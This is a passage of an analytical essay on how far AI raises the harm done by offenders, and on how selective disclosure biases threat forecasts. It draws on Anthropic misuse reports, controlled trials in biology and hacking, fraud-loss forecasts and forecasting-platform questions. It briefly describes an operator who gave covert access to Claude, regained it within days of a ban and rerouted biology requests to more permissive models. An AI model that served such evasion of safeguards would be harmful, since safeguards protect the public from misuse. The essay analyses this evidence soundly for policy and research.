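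Suppose another ten offenders escape detection and AI makes each of them 20 times as harmful. The true average uplift rises from 1.3 to about 1.5, still far below the fivefold uplift in the published cases. It would take about 250 such offenders to raise the average to five. But the largest uplift is now 20, four times the largest in the published cases. The 20 published cases therefore overstate the uplift for a typical offender while understating it for the most dangerous ones.

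None of the published cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except one in which a rival developer was copying Claude's abilities. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged the uplift to be mainly clerical and much lower than a stronger model would have provided. That judgement is also an inference, and it is weak evidence of what someone could do with a better model.

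Cases also go out of date quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it would have more than tripled over the eight months that Anthropic's report covers. (A model that can do longer tasks won't necessarily cause proportionately more harm.)

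Some of the harm happens where the AI company can't see it. A consultant used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic could see how the consultant built it but not what the intelligence service did with it.

### Trials with a comparison group

A controlled trial randomly assigns participants to work with or without AI. The results of the group without AI provide an estimate of how the AI users would have done without it, which no incident report can provide.

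*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 with some safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

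With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through the tasks before failing. Still, the result is much less alarming than the models' test scores. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

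Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, which protected the trial from selective disclosure. Otherwise they could have led with their most impressive result, which was that among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others.

A recent hacking trial found a much larger effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack identical copies of a test network and scored points for each weakness they demonstrated.

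| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 2.5 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 0.9 |
| Participants who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 |

The AI user did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. But someone who published only the best performance from each group would conclude that AI had made the testers slightly worse.

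Trials also differ in what they compare AI with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a five-hour planning exercise on biological weapons in which ten novices used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. If the two groups did equally well, releasing Beam would give offenders nothing they couldn't already get, even if both models were far more useful than a search engine. This design is close to the comparison with the best alternative, but it can't show how much harm AI adds overall.

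Developers' safety tests sometimes have no comparison group, so someone has to estimate the result without AI. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes two-person teams that took 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. No team did the work without AI, but graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days, which implies that AI made the teams 20 to 48 times as fast.

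Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that seven of nine participants in a similar exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Such opinions are weak evidence. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Experts also disagreed when rating Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

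### Whether trials and cases agree about novices and experts

The published cases and the trials seem to disagree about novices. Anthropic's report says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but Hong and colleagues found little benefit for beginners. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* also found little benefit in a randomised trial of 157 less-skilled participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND later summarised the uplift as statistically insignificant and said participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI.

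Newer models probably explain part of the disagreement. RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that the agents available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The study compares agents with people, so it doesn't directly measure how much a novice gains by using one. Yu and colleagues' results support RAND's finding, though. When they ran their AI agent with nobody guiding it, it scored 76, more than the average tester who used it, so a beginner who left the agent alone might have done about as well. But the unguided agent never reached the internal network, while 13 of the 20 testers with AI did.

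Uplift also depends on the type of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done on a computer, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, from roughly 5% to just over 17%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Hacking and fraud happen mostly on computers, so the laboratory result is a poor guide to uplift in those areas.

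Selection could produce the disagreement even if neither the models nor the tasks differed. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt something with AI and 1,000 attempt it without, and both groups succeed at the rates in Hong and colleagues' main result. An AI company that could see everything its users did would find 52 successful novices in its logs, but would have no record of the 66 who succeeded without AI. All 52 cases would look like evidence that AI lets novices do difficult things, although AI hadn't increased the number of successes.

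Cases and trials agree better about people who already have some skill. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that in a large hacking competition, experienced teams gained from AI agents while less-skilled teams did worse with them. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because the agents weren't randomly assigned. Teams registered as either human-only or AI teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, so those with AI may have differed in other ways. The Cambridge study of criminal forums also found that AI helped skilled people more than beginners.

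None of the trials reproduces the conditions of a crime. Volunteers don't risk prison, and researchers assign their tasks. Real offenders can choose the crimes where AI helps most, so a trial may underestimate what they gain. It may also overestimate the gain if the researchers switch off safeguards that would stop an ordinary user.

### Cases withheld for security reasons

Anthropic's report describes five cases of biological research but withholds the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques. It describes the people involved as working scientists, doesn't accuse them of intending harm, and says that identifying them could put them at risk. Publishing the techniques could also help someone copy them.

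These are good reasons to withhold the details, but an outside biologist would need them to estimate the uplift. Nobody can judge how hard the work would have been without Claude unless they know what the researchers were trying to do. Withholding therefore weakens the evidence even from cases that a company publishes.

It is harder to say whether companies or governments are also keeping more serious cases entirely secret. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. The lack of earlier public cases was therefore poor evidence that nobody was using AI this way. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies, so some officials probably know more about these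 five cases than the public does. They may also know of worse cases, but the public can't tell from their silence, because officials would also say nothing if there were no such cases.

If the most serious cases are kept secret, public estimates of uplift omit them, just as they omit offenders who escape detection. The estimated average may be only slightly too low, but the estimated maximum could be far too low. Secrecy can also make a weak case seem stronger, because readers may assume that the missing details are the alarming ones.

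Companies could reduce both problems by letting independent experts with security clearance read the full files and publish their own ratings of uplift. They could also say how many cases they have withheld. Anthropic gave some context of this kind when it reported that a search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science.

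### What would measure uplift in the field

The most useful data would cover the same offenders before and after they gained access to AI, along with similar offenders who never did. Researchers could match the two groups by experience, as Yu and colleagues did. Suppose fraud gangs that start using AI go from 10 victims a month to 18, while similar gangs without AI go from 10 to 12 over the same period:

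uplift = (18 ÷ 10) ÷ (12 ÷ 10) = 1.5

A simple before-and-after comparison would give 1.8, because it would credit AI with growth that also occurred among gangs without it.

Gangs don't adopt AI at random, however. If those already expanding are the most likely to adopt it, even the matched comparison will overestimate uplift. Events that offenders don't control, such as an outage or a ban, would give better evidence. If a gang's victims fall from 18 a month to 15 after an AI company bans its accounts, and nothing else has changed, the banned model had been giving the gang an uplift of 1.2 over its best alternative.

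Offenders may find that alternative quickly. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, the operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude regained access within days of a ban. The operator also modified the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. If switching is that easy, any single model may add little, even though AI as a whole adds a lot.

Uplift could also be estimated from groups that were active before they used AI. Security companies could compare how long the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report takes to replace malware their products have detected with how long it took before it used AI. They would need to make the same comparison over the same period for groups that don't use AI, since everyone may have become faster.

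The dating-app studio may have run something like an experiment on its customers. It mixed real people and AI personas in the same feed of profiles, with about one real person for every three personas. If investigators obtained its payment records, they could compare how much customers spent on each. The comparison would be imperfect because the real people also made video calls and used AI to suggest their replies.

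AI companies could start with a random sample of the accounts they ban, instead of the most striking ones. Risk scores like those in the study of 832 banned accounts wouldn't be enough, because they don't measure how much Claude added. For each account, investigators would need to find out what the offender could do before using AI. That will often be impossible from the logs alone, so they would need help from the police and from security companies that had tracked the same people earlier.

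## How selective disclosure distorts threat forecasts

Forecasters usually start from recorded cases, so errors in the record carry over into their forecasts, and compounding can make the errors much larger. Suppose AI-enabled crime grows by 20% a year while the share of cases in which someone recognises the AI doubles every year. Recorded cases then grow 2.4-fold (1.2 × 2) each year. After three years, the count has risen almost 14-fold, but crime has risen only 1.7-fold. If that share had stayed constant, the count would have grown only as fast as crime.

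Recognition can't keep doubling. If it started at 10%, it reached 80% after three years and has little room left to grow. A forecaster who extends the trend for another three years will predict a further 14-fold rise in recorded cases, but if crime keeps growing by 20% a year, recorded cases can rise at most 2.2-fold. The forecaster might then credit a new law with ending a crime wave, although crime grew at the same pace throughout.

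Forecasts can end up in the counts that later forecasters use. *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is based on news stories that predicted attacks but reported none. The OECD correctly classifies it as a hazard, but anyone who extrapolates from the combined total of incidents and hazards is partly extrapolating from other people's predictions.

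### Deloitte's $40 billion

The best-known forecast of AI-enabled fraud comes from the consultancy Deloitte. It predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable American fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, and gave the growth rate as 32% a year. (That rate would actually produce about $37 billion. Reaching $40 billion takes 34%.)

Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of crime in the FBI's annual report for exposure to generative AI. It then assigned growth rates to the types under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions about how quickly criminals would adopt the technology. Deloitte drew on past trends and the judgement of its own fraud specialists to set the growth rates, but its note on the method doesn't list the rates.

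*The $16.6 Billion Shadow* quotes the FBI's total for all reported losses in 2024 as $16.6 billion, up 33%, which puts the 2023 total at about $12.5 billion. Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion therefore covered nearly everything Americans reported losing to internet crime that year, with or without AI. Auto Finance News nevertheless described all of it as losses tied to generative AI. Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* (2024) presented the forecast as a threat to banks, although the FBI's figures cover losses reported by victims of all kinds.

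Losses were already growing this fast before criminals had chatbots. The FBI's total rose from $2.7 billion for 2018 (Good Judgment Open, *What will be the total monetary value of victim losses*, 2019) to $10.3 billion for 2022. That is a 3.8-fold rise in four years, and ChatGPT existed only for the last month of that period. Deloitte predicted a 3.3-fold rise over the next four years, so its forecast could come true even if generative AI added nothing. Deloitte published no forecast without AI for comparison.

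The table compares steady growth towards $40 billion with the FBI's figures. The total for 2025 comes from Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

| Year | Path to $40 billion | All losses reported to the FBI | Losses the FBI labelled AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | about $12.5 billion | no figure |
| 2024 | $16.5 billion | $16.6 billion | no figure |
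| 2025 | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2026 | $29.8 billion | not yet published | not yet published |
| 2027 | $40.0 billion | – | – |

Deloitte's forecast for 2025 was only 6% too high if it meant all reported losses, but about 25 times the FBI's figure if it meant losses from AI. The FBI's figure for AI losses is itself unreliable and could be too high or too low. Deloitte's wording allows either reading, so both defenders and critics of the forecast can cite official data.

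Even the first reading may soon look worse, because reported losses grew by 26% in 2025 and would have to grow by 38% a year in 2026 and 2027 to reach $40 billion. If they do, part of the growth could come from victims becoming more willing to complain.

Deloitte later forecast losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves. Using 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories, it predicted in its baseline scenario that losses would rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year, half the rate in the earlier forecast. The two forecasts don't contradict each other because they cover different crimes, but someone who wants an alarming figure can cite only the first.

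### What the experts had seen

Asking experts is an obvious alternative to extending a trend, and asking many of them reduces the effect of any one person's mistakes. But it doesn't reduce a mistake they all share:

panel's error = shared error + average of individual errors

Suppose the published cases make AI-enabled attacks look three times as common as they are, and nine experts base their estimates on those cases. Some estimates will be more than triple the true figure and some less, but their average will probably be about triple. With 900 experts, the average would be even more likely to fall close to that same wrong number.

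Most panels don't document what their members had read, but one forecasting question shows how selective disclosure can affect a forecast. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) gave every forecaster the same background. It included Anthropic's disputed estimate that AI had done 80–90% of the work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, and a survey in which half of the respondents at infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. Like McAfee's survey on voice scams, that survey probably measured what respondents suspected more than what they had experienced.

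*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a larger exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked AI experts in May and June 2026 to predict how much money victims would tell the FBI they had lost, a figure that is published every year.

| Median expert forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

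Assuming steady growth between the 2026 and 2028 forecasts, losses in 2027 would be about $39 billion if progress is rapid and $30 billion if it is slow. The rapid-progress figure almost matches Deloitte's, but this is weak confirmation because the experts and Deloitte based their forecasts on the same FBI series. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages, the uses of AI that victims and journalists notice most easily, to drive the losses.

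Officials may have better evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of an intelligence agency and can presumably draw on cases that the press hasn't reported. It judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Outsiders can't check how much secret evidence supports this judgement or derive a number of attacks from it.

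### A risk model built from public cases

A risk model breaks a forecast into parts, so readers can see where each number came from. The most detailed public example for AI-enabled hacking is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, each with the same basic structure:

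yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They first estimated each part assuming attackers got negligible help from AI. Then they estimated how the parts would change if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly hard hacking tasks.

In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware against businesses with 75 to 250 employees. To estimate the number of such groups, the researchers began with LockBit, which reportedly had 193 affiliates (criminals who rent its ransomware) at its peak. They assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three largest gangs and 50 for each of five others, for a total of 700. They judged that about 200 of these affiliates were groups of the right size, and assumed that 40% of those attacked businesses of this size. From published figures, they estimated that 40% of attackers both encrypted and stole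 data, and that 29% got in through a software vulnerability. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

To estimate the number of attacks per group, they looked at victim counts for LockBit and another gang, RansomHub, and at court cases against two LockBit affiliates. RansomHub claimed 88 attacks in one month. If it had as many affiliates as LockBit, each affiliate carried out about six successful attacks a year. But gangs mainly name victims who refuse to pay. If 30% of victims pay, as they assume in the model, and none of those victims are among the 88, the true figure is about eight.

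Errors like this directly affect the estimate of harm in dollars. They matter less for the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it, because an error that changes both by the same proportion cancels out.

Errors in the estimated chance of success don't cancel out as easily, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues assumed that an attacker without AI gets in 60% of the time, so AI could raise that rate at most 1.7-fold. If the true rate were 30%, AI could raise it 3.3-fold. The researchers acknowledge that attackers mostly reveal their successes and that data on the success of individual steps is rare. If failures are missing from the data behind the 60% figure, the model will overstate how often attackers succeed without AI and understate how much AI could help them.

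The method could make this worse. To save time, the researchers did not ask for estimates of AI's effect on any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. A step that looked that reliable only because failures went unreported would drop out of the uplift calculation.

Unrecognised AI use could have a similar effect. Much of the baseline data comes from the two or three years before the study, and the researchers argue that models were still bad at hacking tasks then. But a model that fails at hacking can still write a good phishing email. The baseline for phishing may therefore already include AI-assisted crimes, which would make the estimated uplift from AI too small.

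The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom estimated AI's effect in the ransomware scenario. All nine saw the same baseline figures before giving their estimates, which they then discussed and revised. Murray and colleagues mention that the specialists who reviewed the baselines were at risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown. Anchoring could have affected this panel too. One panellist gave a figure only a third of the baseline, which the researchers suspect was an oversight, though it is impossible to tell from the number alone whether it was an oversight or an independent opinion.

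For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different specialists. Its answers varied less than the human experts' did, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because all five simulated specialists rely on the same training data. In the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the model did, in places more than ten times as large.

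In the models, late-2025 AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their main achievement is publishing the inputs, so a critic can replace the 60% with 30% and see what changes.

The baseline also matters when a company sets a limit on how much harm a new model may add. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, calculated how much uplift it would take to add $1 billion or $10 billion to the world's losses. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, a 1% increase adds $1 billion, but if hidden losses bring the total to $1 trillion, a 0.1% increase is enough. GovAI's summary of that work, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, says the researchers reviewed 27 estimates and warns that security vendors' figures may be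 inflated. A baseline could therefore be too low because victims don't report their losses, or too high because it relies on vendors' figures.

### How a question can resolve "no" after an attack

On forecasting platforms, people give probabilities for precisely worded questions, and an organiser later "resolves" each question as yes or no. The RAND question was whether an AI-enabled attack by a state actor would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The final forecast from its 67 participants was 4%, and it resolved as no.

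To resolve the forecasting question as yes, the organiser needed credible reports that state-linked attackers had made substantial use of AI and had disrupted something important, for example by causing an outage of at least two hours. If a power company suffered such an attack but called it a technical fault, or if investigators never learned that AI had written the malware, the question would still resolve as no.

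Suppose the forecasters had thought there was a 30% chance of one such attack. They might also have expected a 40% chance that investigators would recognise the AI, a 60% chance that somebody would then attribute the attack to a state, and a 50% chance that all this would become public in time:

30% × 40% × 60% × 50% = 3.6%

A forecast of 4% is therefore compatible with a belief that an attack was fairly likely. (The percentages are invented, and the forecasters may simply have thought an attack improbable.)

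The deadline alone could make a large difference. RAND resolved the question on the day it closed, just over six months after opening it. Anthropic took about two months to publish the GTG-1002 case. With the same delay, an attack in the last two months, nearly a third of the period, would have become public too late to count.

The question could also have wrongly resolved as yes. Under its rules, credible reporting that called an attack "AI-powered" or something similar counted as evidence, and AI-written phishing counted as AI use. An ordinary state attack might have counted as AI-enabled just because a vendor labeled it carelessly.

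Older questions also relied on publicity. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked on the platform Metaculus whether people would "widely" attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* required credible sources to report the attack. Both resolved as no. A disaster costing $1 billion is hard to hide, so the first "no" is good evidence that none occurred. A "no" on *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, also by dschwarz and will_aldred, would tell us much less, because a company still has its designs after a thief copies them, so it may never notice.

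When an attack stays hidden, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance scores worse than one who gave it 4%, and will probably give a lower estimate next time. Good scores on such questions therefore show skill at predicting what will become public rather than what attacks will happen.

### The deepfakes that researchers expected

Forecasts can also predict the wrong kind of harm. For most of the past decade, researchers built deepfake detectors mainly to catch fake videos of politicians and other public figures, which they feared would swing elections or destroy trust in video evidence. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, May 2026) argues that this threat did not arrive and that other harms grew instead.

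Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) dealt with videos of public figures. Another 111 dealt with fake audio, almost always recordings rather than live calls. Only one dealt with sexual images of classmates, colleagues or other private individuals.

Yet Raza finds no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024, when the United States, India, Indonesia and Britain all voted. Non-consensual sexual images, voice-cloning scams and frauds like the one against Arup did increase. In South Korea, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

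Researchers could have predicted some of this. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. The first well-known cases were therefore sexual abuse, but most researchers prepared for more fakes of famous people instead of more sexual abuse. Raza blames this partly on the data, since videos of celebrities are easy to collect and share while abuse images are not, and partly on the attention that political fakes receive.

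Raza's evidence on political videos escapes selective disclosure fairly well. A fake that reaches millions of voters is public by design, and journalists are eager to report one, so the data are unlikely to miss major cases. But "decided an election" is a very demanding test, because nobody can rerun the vote without the video. Raza applies no such test to the other harms and counts every recorded image or complaint.

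The growth figures are weaker. A 260-fold rise from a base of 13 videos could reflect changes in where the charity looked and what people sent it, as well as more abuse. Raza says undercounting of private images and voice scams only strengthens the argument. That is true of the gap between research and harm if undercounting is the only error, but some supposed voice clones are probably human impersonators, so voice cloning may also be overcounted.

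A more basic problem with the FBI evidence is that it is unclear where Raza's figures for the years before 2025 could have come from. Raza says the bureau has flagged incidents involving synthetic media since 2022, and describes complaints rising more than tenfold and losses in the billions. But KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) says that the bureau's report for 2025 was the first to give losses from AI-related scams, which came to less than $1 billion.

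The argument about research priorities doesn't depend on that series. One paper on sexual images of private individuals is too few even if the number of victims grew much more slowly than Raza thinks. Deciding how to divide money among the neglected harms would require better figures.

### Forecasting from a record that changes

Forecasters can avoid much of this confusion by naming the figure they are predicting and who will publish it. For example, anyone can check a forecast of the losses that victims report to the FBI for 2027. To make a forecast of "fraud enabled by generative AI" checkable, the forecaster would also have to say who will decide which frauds qualify.

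Forecasters should also predict the reporting rate separately from the amount of crime. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related in 2025. The table shows what that count would be in 2027 under different assumptions, ignoring false labels.

| AI-enabled crimes, 2025–2027 | Share of victims who mention AI stays the same | Share doubles |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 22,000 | 45,000 |
| Growth of 20% a year | 32,000 | 64,000 |
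| Crimes double | 45,000 | 89,000 |

If the FBI reports 45,000 complaints for 2027, crime may have doubled or stayed flat. Publishing the whole table in advance would show both possibilities, whereas a single forecast of 45,000 would look like a success in either case. Yearly victim surveys or checks of solved cases could narrow the possibilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress are a good start, but they don't distinguish changes in crime from changes in reporting.

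Organisers of expert panels could test how much published cases influence forecasts. They could randomly assign half the panel to read accounts of the best-known AI attacks and the other half to read a random sample of incident responders' files, then compare the two groups' forecasts. A large difference would show that the choice of evidence strongly affected them.

Forecasting questions need more time before they resolve. Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) asked whether losses reported to the FBI for 2022 would reach $9 billion. It closed to forecasts at the end of that year and resolved after the FBI's report the following spring put the total at $10.3 billion. No such official figure exists for AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, so an organiser could instead ask separately whether credible sources will report an attack by the deadline and whether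 a panel with access to confidential files will conclude, two years later, that one took place. The difference between the two forecasts would estimate how much forecasters expect to stay hidden.
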